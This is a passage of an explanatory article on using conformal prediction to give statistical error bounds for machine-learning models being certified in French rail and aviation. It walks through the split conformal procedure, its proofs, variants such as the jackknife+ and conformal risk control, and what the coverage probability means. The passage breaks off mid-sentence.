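# Conformal prediction as evidence for certifying machine learning in French industry

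## Why certifying a learned model calls for a bound on its error

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error margin around the output of a machine-learning model. An engineer compares a trained model's answers with the correct ones on examples kept aside for that purpose, then uses the errors to widen every later answer. A predicted number becomes an interval, and a box around an object becomes a larger box. If the later data resemble the examples kept aside, the widened answer contains the truth at a rate the engineer chose beforehand, such as nine times in ten. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s.

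In the early 2020s, French manufacturers and research institutes began applying conformal prediction to models they hope to install in trains, aircraft and industrial plants. Much of their work comes from DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a research programme that joins academic and industrial partners in France and Québec. IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute in Toulouse, helps run DEEL. According to the institute's *DEEL project*, DEEL has become part of ANITI (the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute), one of four French AI institutes dating from 2019. Confiance.ai is a French programme in which industrial and academic partners work on engineering trustworthy AI for critical systems.

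A critical system, one whose failure can kill people or cause serious damage, must pass certification before it enters service.

### Who certifies, and on what evidence

The fullest French account of the problem is *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from DEEL's certification working group, whose members came from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the national railway company SNCF and seven other organisations. The paper describes the goal of certification as confidence, based on structured evidence, that a system will perform its intended function correctly and safely. The certifier is whoever decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

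In European aviation, the certifying authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). On the railways, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case (the file of arguments and evidence for its safety), then writes a report. The authority relies on the assessor's opinion, and an applicant who fails to convince the assessor may have to produce more evidence. European rail rules allow applicants to show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar existing one, or analysing the risk explicitly. The French call the comparison GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"). Under this test, an autonomous train would have to be at least as safe overall as today's service. No authority certifies the individual components of cars, although each new vehicle model must meet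 national and international norms, and manufacturers follow safety standards such as ISO 26262 voluntarily.

The EU's AI Act leaves these decisions where they are, relying on each sector's legislation to introduce AI requirements for civil aviation and rail, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Aviation's rules are still in draft. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to the comments it received. Until the rules are final, applicants work from a series of concept papers. In the second, released in March 2024 and covered by AIN (2024), EASA warns that the text is not yet definitive guidance and lists the sources of uncertainty particular to machine learning among the main challenges.

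### Software with requirements, and software without

Certifiers have assessed software for decades, using a method reliable enough for airliners. Engineers first list the functions the aircraft needs and rate how bad the loss of each would be, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The rating sets an assurance level, from E up to A, which determines how strictly the team must work. The team then writes requirements, refines them until a programmer can code from them, and tests the code against them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* stresses that developers must trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one.

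This procedure assumes that software errors are systematic. A conventional program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, so its errors are mistakes that people made and can remove. A chip can also fail at random, so engineers give it a failure rate. ISO 26262 therefore covers both random and systematic errors in hardware, but only systematic errors in software. For software, engineers rely on a strict process instead of stating an error rate.

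A learned model breaks the assumption. A *model* here is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a prediction. Most of this work concerns neural networks, which contain a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets their values by adjusting them until the predictions fit examples whose correct answers are known. The specification can still start with the requirement "detect every pedestrian", but the difficulty is in refining it into more detailed requirements. Delseny and colleagues start with a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but "person" is in turn defined as "human", and no chain of definitions ever reaches pixels. They conclude that the examples are part of the specification, so the dataset must meet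 the usual demands on a specification, such as completeness and correctness. The parameters can't be traced back to any written requirement.

A team also cannot expect to remove the errors one by one. A network learns from a finite sample and will generally be somewhat wrong on inputs outside it, even when every component works as built. The car industry has had to extend its standards for this reason. ISO 26262 covers failures, and a companion document on the "safety of the intended function" covers equipment that misjudges the situation without failing. The edition of the European railway software standard that Delseny and colleagues reviewed recommended AI only for functions at the lowest safety level.

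If a learned model's errors cannot be eliminated, the certifier needs to know their size and frequency. Delseny and colleagues suggest treating the model somewhat like hardware, with an acceptable error rate written into its specification. There is a precedent for certifying a statistical component. Aircraft positioning systems use Kalman filters, algorithms that estimate a position from noisy measurements and give a confidence region around it. A dedicated standard, DO-229, details how to validate them. But the filter's error estimate relies on physical models of satellite errors, gravity and the ionosphere, which supply upper bounds on the real errors. No comparable physical model exists for a neural network's errors on photographs, so any bound on them has to come from data.

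### A network that locates a railway signal

On French high-speed lines the signals appear on a display in the cab, but on secondary lines the driver still has to read coloured lights beside the track, and refitting the whole network would cost too much. A camera and a detector could help. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) addresses the first step of such a system, which takes an image from the front of the train and returns a box around each signal. Later steps check the location and recognise what the signal displays.

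For data they used 41 videos of French lines filmed from the driver's position. They extracted 3,414 images and drew a box by hand around every visible signal. Each image with its hand-drawn boxes is a labelled example, and in one series of experiments they divided the examples into three groups:

- 1,414 images served as *training data*, the examples from which the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. (The detectors had already learned from other images; this was additional training on railway scenes.)
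- 1,000 images formed the *calibration set*, labelled examples that played no part in training and from which one computes the size of the error margin.
- 1,000 images were *test data*, kept out of both earlier steps so that the researchers could check the result.

Statisticians regard such examples as draws from a *distribution*, the full pattern of what can turn up and how often: so many night scenes, so much snow, so many signals half hidden by foliage, each with its correct boxes. Nobody knows the distribution itself, only samples from it. A method is *distribution-free* if its guarantee holds whatever the distribution is, without assuming, for example, that errors follow a bell curve. The guarantee still requires the data met in operation to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A method treats a model as a *black box* when it uses only the model's inputs and outputs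 and assumes nothing about what happens in between. Conformal prediction is distribution-free and treats the model as a black box, which explains much of its appeal to people who must vouch for a network whose inner workings they cannot interpret.

The usual measure of a signal detector's quality is average precision. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real signal, recall is the share of real signals that the detector found, and average precision combines the two into one figure between 0 and 1. Andéol and colleagues measured values from 0.23 to 0.45. Those are low, but a better score would still not be enough for an assessor, because a predicted box can count as a match while missing much of the signal. The researchers accepted a box if its overlap with the true one, divided by the total area the two cover together, reached 0.3. A box of exactly the right size, shifted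 sideways by half its width, has a ratio of 0.33, since the overlap is half a box and the total area is one and a half boxes. It counts as correct with half the signal outside it. If the next stage reads only the pixels inside the box, it may not receive the lamp that is lit.

An assessor could not infer from an average precision of 0.95 how far the next predicted box may be from the signal. That figure is also an average over the test images, which do not cover everything on the railway. Delseny and colleagues expect performance to be worse in operation than on the dataset because real life is more varied, and they warn against using dataset probabilities as safety indicators without further argument.

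The detector also outputs a confidence score with each box, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that it is right nine times in ten. Classifiers commonly produce such scores with a function called softmax, which rescales any list of numbers into positive values that add up to one. These values look like probabilities but need not match any observed frequency. Delseny and colleagues call reading them as confidence "usually wrong" unless somebody has taken particular care, and they point to inputs built to fool a network that still get high scores. Even a reliable score would only indicate whether the box contains an object, while the assessor wants to know where the object's edges are. A missed signal has no box and therefore no score. Before their additional training, two of the detectors missed the signals in so many images that enlarging the boxes could not have brought the share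 of missed signals down to a target of 10%.

It would be more useful to tell an assessor that each box, if enlarged by a given number of pixels on every side, will contain the whole signal at least 90% of the time. The designers of the next stage can plan for a margin given in pixels, and new data could show that the percentage is wrong.

Statistical learning theory has long offered bounds on error, and the white paper shows why they do not help here. They say that, with high probability, the true error rate of a model is at most its error rate on the training data plus a gap:

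$$R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \text{gap}, \qquad \text{gap} \approx \sqrt{V/N},$$

leaving aside constants and a smaller term. $N$ is the number of training examples and $V$ measures the complexity of the family of functions from which training selects the model. For a deep network Delseny and colleagues take $V = 10^5$. A gap of $10^{-5}$ then requires about $10^{15}$ examples, and the railway dataset has 3,414 images. They mention sharper bounds as a subject of research, and conformal prediction as a way to bring stated confidence into line with observed outcomes. Because the calibration examples took no part in training, the complexity of the network drops out of the conformal guarantee, and a thousand images become enough to say something.

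### Bound, proof and Bayesian estimate

People in this field use "guarantee" for different kinds of claims. A *statistical bound*, such as the conformal one, limits how often a procedure errs over many repetitions, given an assumption about how the data arise. A *formal proof* shows that a network satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a given range. A *Bayesian estimate* expresses a degree of belief about the error, which the analyst forms by updating assumed prior probabilities with the data.

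Formal proof is the strongest of these where it applies. Researchers have used a tool called Reluplex to verify properties of networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions, for instance that no strong alert occurs when the other aircraft is far above or below. The tool handles properties that can be written as linear relations between variables, on networks of moderate size. "The box contains the signal" can't be written this way, because a signal, like a pedestrian, is hard to define in those terms. One can try to prove that a small change to an image leaves the detector's answer unchanged, but such a proof doesn't show that the original answer was correct.

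A Bayesian method could also be used for the signal detector, and other researchers have built Bayesian object detectors. The results of such a method depend on the prior and on the assumed form of the model. Andéol and colleagues preferred a distribution-free method because reliable assumptions of this kind are often hard to make in industry. Safety engineers still need degrees of belief elsewhere, because some aviation targets are as low as one loss of a function per billion flight hours, and no test campaign can observe such rare events often enough to measure their frequency. Delseny and colleagues consider the subjective interpretation of probability the most appropriate for handling uncertainty in a safety analysis, and they insist that any such analysis state which interpretation it uses. A conformal bound is used in that analysis as a frequency, so the certifier has to ask exactly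 what it counts.

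## How conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound

To get a conformal bound, engineers sort the calibration errors and work out where the next error is likely to fall in the list. Statisticians were using ranked observations to set tolerance limits in the 1940s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the use of this idea in machine learning to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. The method that grew out of that paper required retraining the model for every possible answer to every new input. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues published *split* conformal prediction, which trains the model once and keeps the calibration examples separate. It is the only form that Andéol and colleagues applied to railway signals.

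### The split conformal procedure

The procedure needs a trained model $\hat f$, $n$ calibration examples $(X_1, Y_1), \ldots, (X_n, Y_n)$, and an error level $\alpha$, which is the share of misses the user accepts.

1. Fix the model. Nobody adjusts it from here on.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number saying how badly the answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for the input $x$. The simplest is the absolute error, $|y - \hat f(x)|$.
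3. Compute the score of each calibration example with its correct answer, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$.
4. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
5. For a new input $x$, return every answer $y$ whose score $s(x, y)$ is at most $\hat q$. These answers form the prediction set.

Take an invented case in which a model estimates the distance to the next signal from an image. Engineers try it on 19 images for which they know the true distance, and the absolute errors, in metres and in increasing order, are

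0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.1, 3.8, 4.4, 5.0, 5.7, 6.3, 7.1, 8.2, 9.0, 10.6, 12.1, 14.5, 23.0.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the threshold $\hat q$ is the 18th smallest error, 14.5 metres. If the model estimates 240 metres for a new image, the prediction set is the interval from 225.5 to 254.5 metres. With the absolute error, the set is always the prediction plus or minus $\hat q$, so there is no need to try candidate distances one at a time. Most of the work is scoring the calibration examples. Engineers who later want a different error level only have to read the new threshold from another position in the sorted list.

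Leaving out the $n+1$ in step 4 can make the bound fail. Suppose there are ten calibration errors and the target is 90% coverage. The ninth smallest error covers nine of the ten calibration examples, but a new error can land in any of eleven positions relative to those ten, and only nine of those positions are at or below the ninth smallest. Coverage would be 9/11, or about 82%. The formula instead gives $k = \lceil 11 \times 0.9 \rceil = 10$, so the bound is the tenth smallest error and coverage is 10/11, or about 91%.

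### Why the bound holds

Counting positions in the same way proves the general result. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new example with its correct answer. This score is unknown when the model makes its prediction, but the prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$. So the task is to find the probability that $S_{n+1}$ is at most the $k$-th smallest calibration score.

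The proof uses exchangeability here, and it is the only assumption about the data. The $n$ calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_{n+1}) \text{ has the same distribution as } (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}),$$

where $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ and $\sigma$ is any reordering of the indices. Since the model and the score are fixed, the same function turns every example into its score, and the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. Then the new score is as likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ as the second smallest, or the largest. Each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$.

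The new score is at or below $\hat q$ exactly when its rank among all $n+1$ scores is $k$ or less. There are $k$ such ranks, so

$$P(\text{the set contains the truth}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example, this probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%. If scores can tie, it is at least that high. This is marginal coverage, averaged over both calibration sets and new inputs.

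Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, which also gives a ceiling:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the truth}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%. Only the upper limit requires the scores to be distinct with probability one. Absolute errors on a continuous quantity usually meet this condition, but errors recorded to the nearest ten metres do not. In the extreme case where every score is the same, the prediction set always contains the true value, whatever $\alpha$ is. For scores that can tie, Angelopoulos and colleagues add to the upper limit the probability that the new score equals one of the others.

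The argument is distribution-free, treats the model as a black box, and does not need a large sample. The examples must be exchangeable but need not be independent. For instance, examples drawn at random without replacement from a finite collection are exchangeable, although they depend slightly on one another.

The argument requires the calibration examples and the new one to have the same relation to the model. Training examples don't meet this requirement, because the model has been adjusted to fit them and its errors on them tend to be smaller than on a new input. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) expect that in practice, intervals built from training errors will contain the truth less often than intended, and they construct a case in which such intervals never contain it.

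An engineering team can also spoil a calibration set in a less obvious way, by calibrating two models and keeping the one with the smaller average error on the calibration examples. The guarantee then no longer holds, and Angelopoulos and colleagues ask students to explain why in an exercise. The team has picked the model partly because it happened to do well on those particular examples, so its errors on them are no longer representative of its error on a new one. The team could avoid this by choosing the model on other labelled data before calibrating it.

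The training data may come from a different source. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) points out that, once the model is trained, the assumption applies only to the calibration and test data. A detector trained on everyday photographs can therefore have a valid railway margin if the calibration images are railway images like those it will process in use.

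### The smallest usable calibration set

The procedure needs a $k$-th smallest score to exist, so $k$ can be at most $n$. Since $n$ is a whole number, that is the same as requiring

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1 \le \alpha(n+1) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, a finite threshold requires at least nine examples. With eight, $k = \lceil 9 \times 0.9 \rceil = \lceil 8.1 \rceil = 9$, but there is no ninth smallest among eight scores, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the procedure returns every possible answer. By the rank argument, a new error has a one in nine chance of being larger than all eight earlier ones, which is more than the one in ten allowed. No finite margin taken from eight errors could therefore guarantee 90% coverage for every distribution.

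Calibration requires at least 99 examples for an error level of 1%, 999 for one in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million. At or just above this minimum, the threshold is the largest calibration score. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.001$, for instance, $k$ is 1,000, so the margin depends entirely on the worst error in the set, and one mislabelled image could double it.

### How the score determines the size of the set

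Any score that the engineer fixes before calibration gives at least $1-\alpha$ coverage, so the engineer can choose between scores by the shape and size of the sets they produce. *PUNCC* (Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux, 2023), the paper that presents DEEL's software library for conformal prediction, calls a set *valid* if it has the promised coverage and *efficient* if it is as small as possible. A procedure that always returned every possible answer would be valid but not efficient.

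The absolute error gives an interval of constant width. In the invented example, the margin is 14.5 metres whether the signal is 50 metres away in sunshine or 800 metres away in fog. That is probably too wide for the near signal and too narrow for the far one.

*Locally scaled error* addresses this with a second model, $\hat\sigma(x)$, which estimates how large the error tends to be for an input like $x$. The score divides the error by that estimate, and the interval multiplies it back in:

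$$s(x,y) = \frac{|y-\hat f(x)|}{\hat\sigma(x)}, \qquad \text{interval: } \hat f(x) \pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x).$$

If $\hat q$ is 2, an image with $\hat\sigma = 3$ metres gets a margin of 6 metres, and one with $\hat\sigma = 20$ metres gets a margin of 40 metres. The engineer must fit $\hat\sigma$ on training data, as with $\hat f$. If $\hat\sigma$ is a poor estimate, the overall coverage still holds, but the wrong images get the wider margins.

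Both of these intervals are symmetric around the prediction, which suits some problems badly. A model might rarely overestimate a distance but sometimes underestimate it by a lot. *Conformalized quantile regression* starts from two models that estimate a low and a high quantile of the answer, such as the distances that the truth falls below 5% and 95% of the time. Together they already form an interval $[\hat l(x), \hat u(x)]$, but nothing guarantees that it contains the truth 90% of the time. The score is the signed distance from the true answer to this interval:

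$$s(x,y) = \max\{\hat l(x) - y,\; y - \hat u(x)\}.$$

For the interval from 230 to 250 metres, a true distance of 256 has a score of 6, and a true distance of 245 has a score of −5 because it is 5 metres inside the nearer end. The final interval is $[\hat l(x) - \hat q,\, \hat u(x) + \hat q]$. If the two models' intervals were too narrow on the calibration set, $\hat q$ is positive and every interval widens, and if they were too wide, $\hat q$ is negative and every interval shrinks.

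When the answer is a label, the prediction set is a list of labels. One simple score is the negative of the probability the classifier assigns to a label, so the procedure returns all labels whose assigned probability is above a cut-off. The calibration errors set the cut-off, and the coverage guarantee holds even if the classifier's softmax values are not real probabilities.

PUNCC also includes *adaptive prediction sets*. The basic version ranks the classifier's labels from most to least probable and scores each label by adding its probability to those of the labels ranked above it. Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.95. On a blurred image, the classifier assigns 0.50 to "stop", 0.30 to "caution", 0.15 to "clear" and 0.05 to "no signal". The scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1, so the set contains the first three labels. On a sharp image, it assigns 0.94 to "stop" and 0.04 to "caution".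 Their scores are 0.94 and 0.98, so the set contains only "stop". The next system can use a larger set as a sign that the image was hard to read.

A well-designed score can't make up for a bad model. Suppose a model answers "400 metres" to every image, on a line where the signals are anywhere from 50 to 800 metres away. Its calibration errors will run into hundreds of metres. If the threshold comes out at 350 metres, the interval is always 50 to 750 metres. That interval contains the true distance at least nine times in ten, as guaranteed, but it's useless to a driver. The upper limit on coverage means that the interval is no wider than this model's errors require, but those errors are large. An assessor who is told only that coverage is 90% can't distinguish this model from an excellent one, because the two differ only in the width of their intervals.

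### Using the same data for training and calibration

Split conformal prediction calibrates on labelled examples that could have improved the model if used for training. According to Barber and colleagues, a small training set may produce a poor model and wide intervals, while a small calibration set makes the margin vary a lot from one draw to the next. Three other methods avoid dividing the data, but they need more computing time or give a weaker guarantee.

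*Full* conformal prediction uses every example for both purposes. To decide whether a candidate answer $y$ belongs in the set, the engineer adds the new input to the training data as if $y$ were its correct answer, retrains the model, and scores all $n+1$ examples with it. The candidate stays if

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of old examples scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{n+1} > \alpha.$$

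With 19 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, a candidate stays in the prediction set only if at least two of the old scores are as high as its own. The guarantee is again $1-\alpha$, provided that the training algorithm doesn't depend on the order of the data. When $y$ is the true answer, the new example has gone through training like all the others, so its score is exchangeable with theirs. Each new input requires retraining the model for every candidate answer, and a distance in metres has infinitely many possible values. Shortcuts exist for some simple models, but retraining a railway detector thousands of times for each frame of video is impractical.

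The *jackknife* is an older method that needs less computation. It trains $n$ models, each with one example left out, and records each model's error on the left-out example. It then trains a final model on all the examples and uses the recorded errors to set the margin around its predictions. This usually works, but Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which it fails completely. They use an absurd training algorithm that produces a model that always predicts 0 if the number of training examples is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose there are 19 examples, all with the correct answer 0. Every leave-one-out model trains on 18 examples, predicts 0 and makes no error, so the margin is zero. The final model trains on all 19 and predicts 1, so the interval contains only the value 1 and never the correct answer.

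The *jackknife+* of Barber and colleagues fixes this by pairing each leave-one-out model's prediction $\hat f_{-i}(x)$ for the new input $x$ with that same model's error $R_i$ on its missing example. The upper end of the interval is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of the values $\hat f_{-i}(x) + R_i$, and the lower end is the $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$-th smallest of the values $\hat f_{-i}(x) - R_i$, where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. *CV+* does the same but leaves out one of $K$ groups of examples at a time, so it trains $K$ models instead of $n$.

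The proven coverage of the jackknife+ is only $1 - 2\alpha$. The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares examples in pairs, each pair under a model trained without either of them. These comparisons can be circular: A's error can be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. With $\alpha = 0.1$, up to a fifth of the examples can therefore have larger errors than nine-tenths of the rest. In split conformal prediction, at most a tenth can, because one model scores every example and the scores form a single ordered list. Barber and colleagues use a contrived example to show that no better general bound is possible for the jackknife+, but in their experiments its coverage was generally very close to $1-\alpha$.

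CV+ has a slightly weaker guarantee of at least $1 - 2\alpha - \sqrt{2/n}$, or about 75.5% with 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$. To claim a proven 90% from the jackknife+, an applicant must run it at $\alpha = 0.05$ and accept wider intervals. The more cautious jackknife-minmax guarantees $1-\alpha$, but Barber and colleagues found its intervals generally too wide. Mendil and colleagues recommend the jackknife+ when labelled data are scarce. For a large pretrained network with a thousand spare images, the split method is the obvious choice because it needs no retraining and has a stronger proven guarantee.

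### Bounding the expected loss

Conformal prediction counts every miss equally, whether an enlarged box leaves out one row of pixels or the whole signal. Yet a missing row may make little difference to the next stage of a system. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to errors that vary in severity.

Their method starts with a family of prediction sets $C_\lambda(x)$ that get larger as a parameter $\lambda$ increases. For a detector, $\lambda$ could be the number of pixels to add around the box. A loss function measures how bad each result is, up to some maximum $B$. Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on calibration example $i$, for instance the share of the object outside the enlarged box, which is 0 for complete containment and 1 for a complete miss. The average calibration loss is $\hat R_n(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda)$.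 Conformal risk control chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies an inequality slightly stricter than "average loss at most $\alpha$":

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

**Theorem.** Suppose the loss functions of the $n$ calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. Suppose also that each $L_i(\lambda)$ never increases as $\lambda$ grows, is continuous from the right, never exceeds $B$, and is at most $\alpha$ at the largest allowed $\lambda$. Then

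$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\right] \le \alpha.$$

Take $n = 99$, losses between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{99} L_i(\lambda) + \frac{1}{100} \le 0.1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{99} L_i(\lambda) \le 9.$$

Suppose the summed loss is 13.6 with a margin of 4 pixels, 9.7 with 8 pixels and 8.9 with 9 pixels. If the engineers consider only whole pixels, they choose 9. If they required only that the average loss be at most 0.1, a sum of up to 9.9 would be allowed and they would choose 8. The conformal rule also adds the term $B/(n+1)$, which counts the new example as if its loss were the worst possible.

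The proof also relies on that reserve. Suppose we knew all $n+1$ losses, including the new one, and let $\lambda'$ be the smallest $\lambda$ at which their average is at most $\alpha$. The real procedure uses $B$ in place of the new loss, which can't be larger than $B$. Any $\lambda$ that passes the real test would therefore pass this imaginary one too, so $\hat\lambda$ is at least as large as $\lambda'$. Because the loss never increases with $\lambda$, the new example's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no larger than its loss at $\lambda'$. Since the examples are exchangeable and $\lambda'$ doesn't depend on their order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is therefore their average, which is at most $\alpha$.

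Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With 19 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the inequality requires the number of misses plus one, divided by 20, to be at most 0.1. This allows one miss, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as before. The minimum sample size is also the same, because $\alpha$ must be at least $B/(n+1)$.

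The bound is also fairly tight. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the losses are non-negative and don't jump at any preset value of $\lambda$, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, or 0.08 in the example with $n = 99$. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a network that marks polyp pixels in medical images. The loss was the share of polyp pixels missed, and the target was 0.1. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the loss averaged 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average was below the target, but with that spread, many individual divisions must have exceeded it.

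An expected loss of 0.1 also does not determine how the losses are distributed. The detector could miss a tenth of every signal, or miss one signal in ten altogether and capture the rest perfectly.

The guarantee depends on the loss never increasing as $\lambda$ grows. This holds automatically for the share of an object missed, because a larger box cannot miss more. But if the engineers also penalise background inside the box, to discourage oversized boxes, the loss falls at first as the box grows and later rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise again, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever $\alpha$ is. They therefore replace the loss at each $\lambda$ with the largest value it takes at that $\lambda$ or anywhere beyond. The replacement can't increase with $\lambda$, so the theorem applies to it, and the bound also holds for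 the real loss, which is never larger. When the real loss rises steeply for large boxes, though, the replacement is high everywhere and there may be no useful $\lambda$.

An alternative is to smooth the average loss curve in the same way, instead of each example's curve. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that this gives a lower curve, but the accompanying rule omits the correction for the unseen example, and its original guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two claims. The first is that a loss that never increases makes the choice of $\lambda$ stable when one example is missing, and the second is that this stability bounds the expected loss. Engineers whose loss rises and falls could therefore still obtain a bound if they can establish stability another way.

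## What the promised probability refers to

Suppose a team calibrates a signal detector on 1,000 images with $\alpha = 0.1$ and reports 90% coverage. The rank argument proves marginal coverage, which is an average over both the images the detector might process and the calibration sets the team might have collected. An assessor could misread this as a guarantee that 90% of the boxes the detector draws from now on will contain their signals, or that every box has a 90% chance of containing its signal, in fog as well as in sunshine.

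### One calibration set among many

To observe marginal coverage as a frequency, the team would have to collect 1,000 images, compute a margin, test it on one new image, then repeat the process with entirely new images. Over many rounds, the box would contain the signal at least 90% of the time. Mendil and colleagues describe the guarantee as a frequency over several sequences of data. In practice, a team calibrates once and applies the same margin to every later image. If the 1,000 images happened to be easy, the margin will be too small for as long as the detector is in service.

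The relevant quantity for that detector is its calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage obtained with the one calibration set actually collected:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \,\big|\, (X_1,Y_1),\ldots,(X_n,Y_n)\big).$$

This depends on which examples the team drew, so it is a random quantity. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, we can work out how it varies. Replace each score by the proportion of all possible scores that lie below it. These proportions spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The coverage of the threshold $\hat q$ is the proportion that belongs to $\hat q$, so it behaves like the $k$-th smallest of $n$ numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a Beta distribution:

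$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

with mean $k/(n+1)$ and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of about 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Nine in ten calibration sets give a coverage between roughly 88.4% and 91.5%. About 48% of the sets give less than 90%, so a team that reports "at least 90%" for its own detector has an almost even chance of being wrong, though usually by very little. Only about 2% of the sets give less than 88%.

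The spread is wider with less data. It is 3 percentage points with 99 examples and 6.5 with 19, as in the invented distance example. In that example, the real coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. In an Oxford lecture, *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, Paoletti (2025) calls the variation negligible once the calibration set is big enough. The size needed depends on the error level. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.001$, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the real error rate has a 13.5% chance ($0.998^{1000}$) of being more than double the stated one.

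Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tried the method on a public collection of 4,601 email messages, some of them spam. He calibrated on 999 messages, tested on 1,000 and aimed for a 5% error rate. Over eight random divisions of the data, the error rate on the test messages ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. The choice of calibration messages explains only part of that spread, because the test sets were about as small and the training algorithm was partly random.

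### Adding a confidence parameter

The tolerance limits of the 1940s already allowed for unlucky samples. A *tolerance region* contains a chosen share of future cases with a chosen probability over the data used to build it, for example 90% of cases with probability 99%. The second number corresponds to the confidence parameter $\delta$, the accepted probability that the calibration set was unlucky and the stated error level does not hold. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, extended the idea from misses to other losses. With $R$ for the expected loss on new data once calibration is over, a procedure gives $(\alpha, \delta)$ *risk-controlling prediction sets* if

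$$P(R \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability refers to the draw of the calibration set.

When the loss is simply hit or miss, the team only has to choose a threshold further up the sorted list. If the threshold is the $k$th smallest of the 1,000 calibration scores, coverage falls below 90% when at least $k$ scores lie below the true 90% point of the score distribution. Each score lies below that point with probability 0.9, so the probability of a shortfall is the chance of $k$ or more successes in 1,000 trials. This is the 48% found above for $k = 901$ and about 9% for $k = 913$. By using the 913th smallest score, the team can state with 90% confidence that this detector's error rate is at most 10%. It could also keep the 901st and state with the same confidence that the error rate is at most about 11.2%. Vovk points out that ordinary split conformal prediction always satisfies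 a guarantee of this kind, with both an error rate and a confidence level, at an error rate somewhat higher than the nominal one.

For other losses, such as the share of a signal outside the box, Bates and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each margin $\lambda$. They choose the smallest margin from which the bound stays below $\alpha$. As in conformal risk control, the loss must not increase as the set grows. Their simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1, it requires

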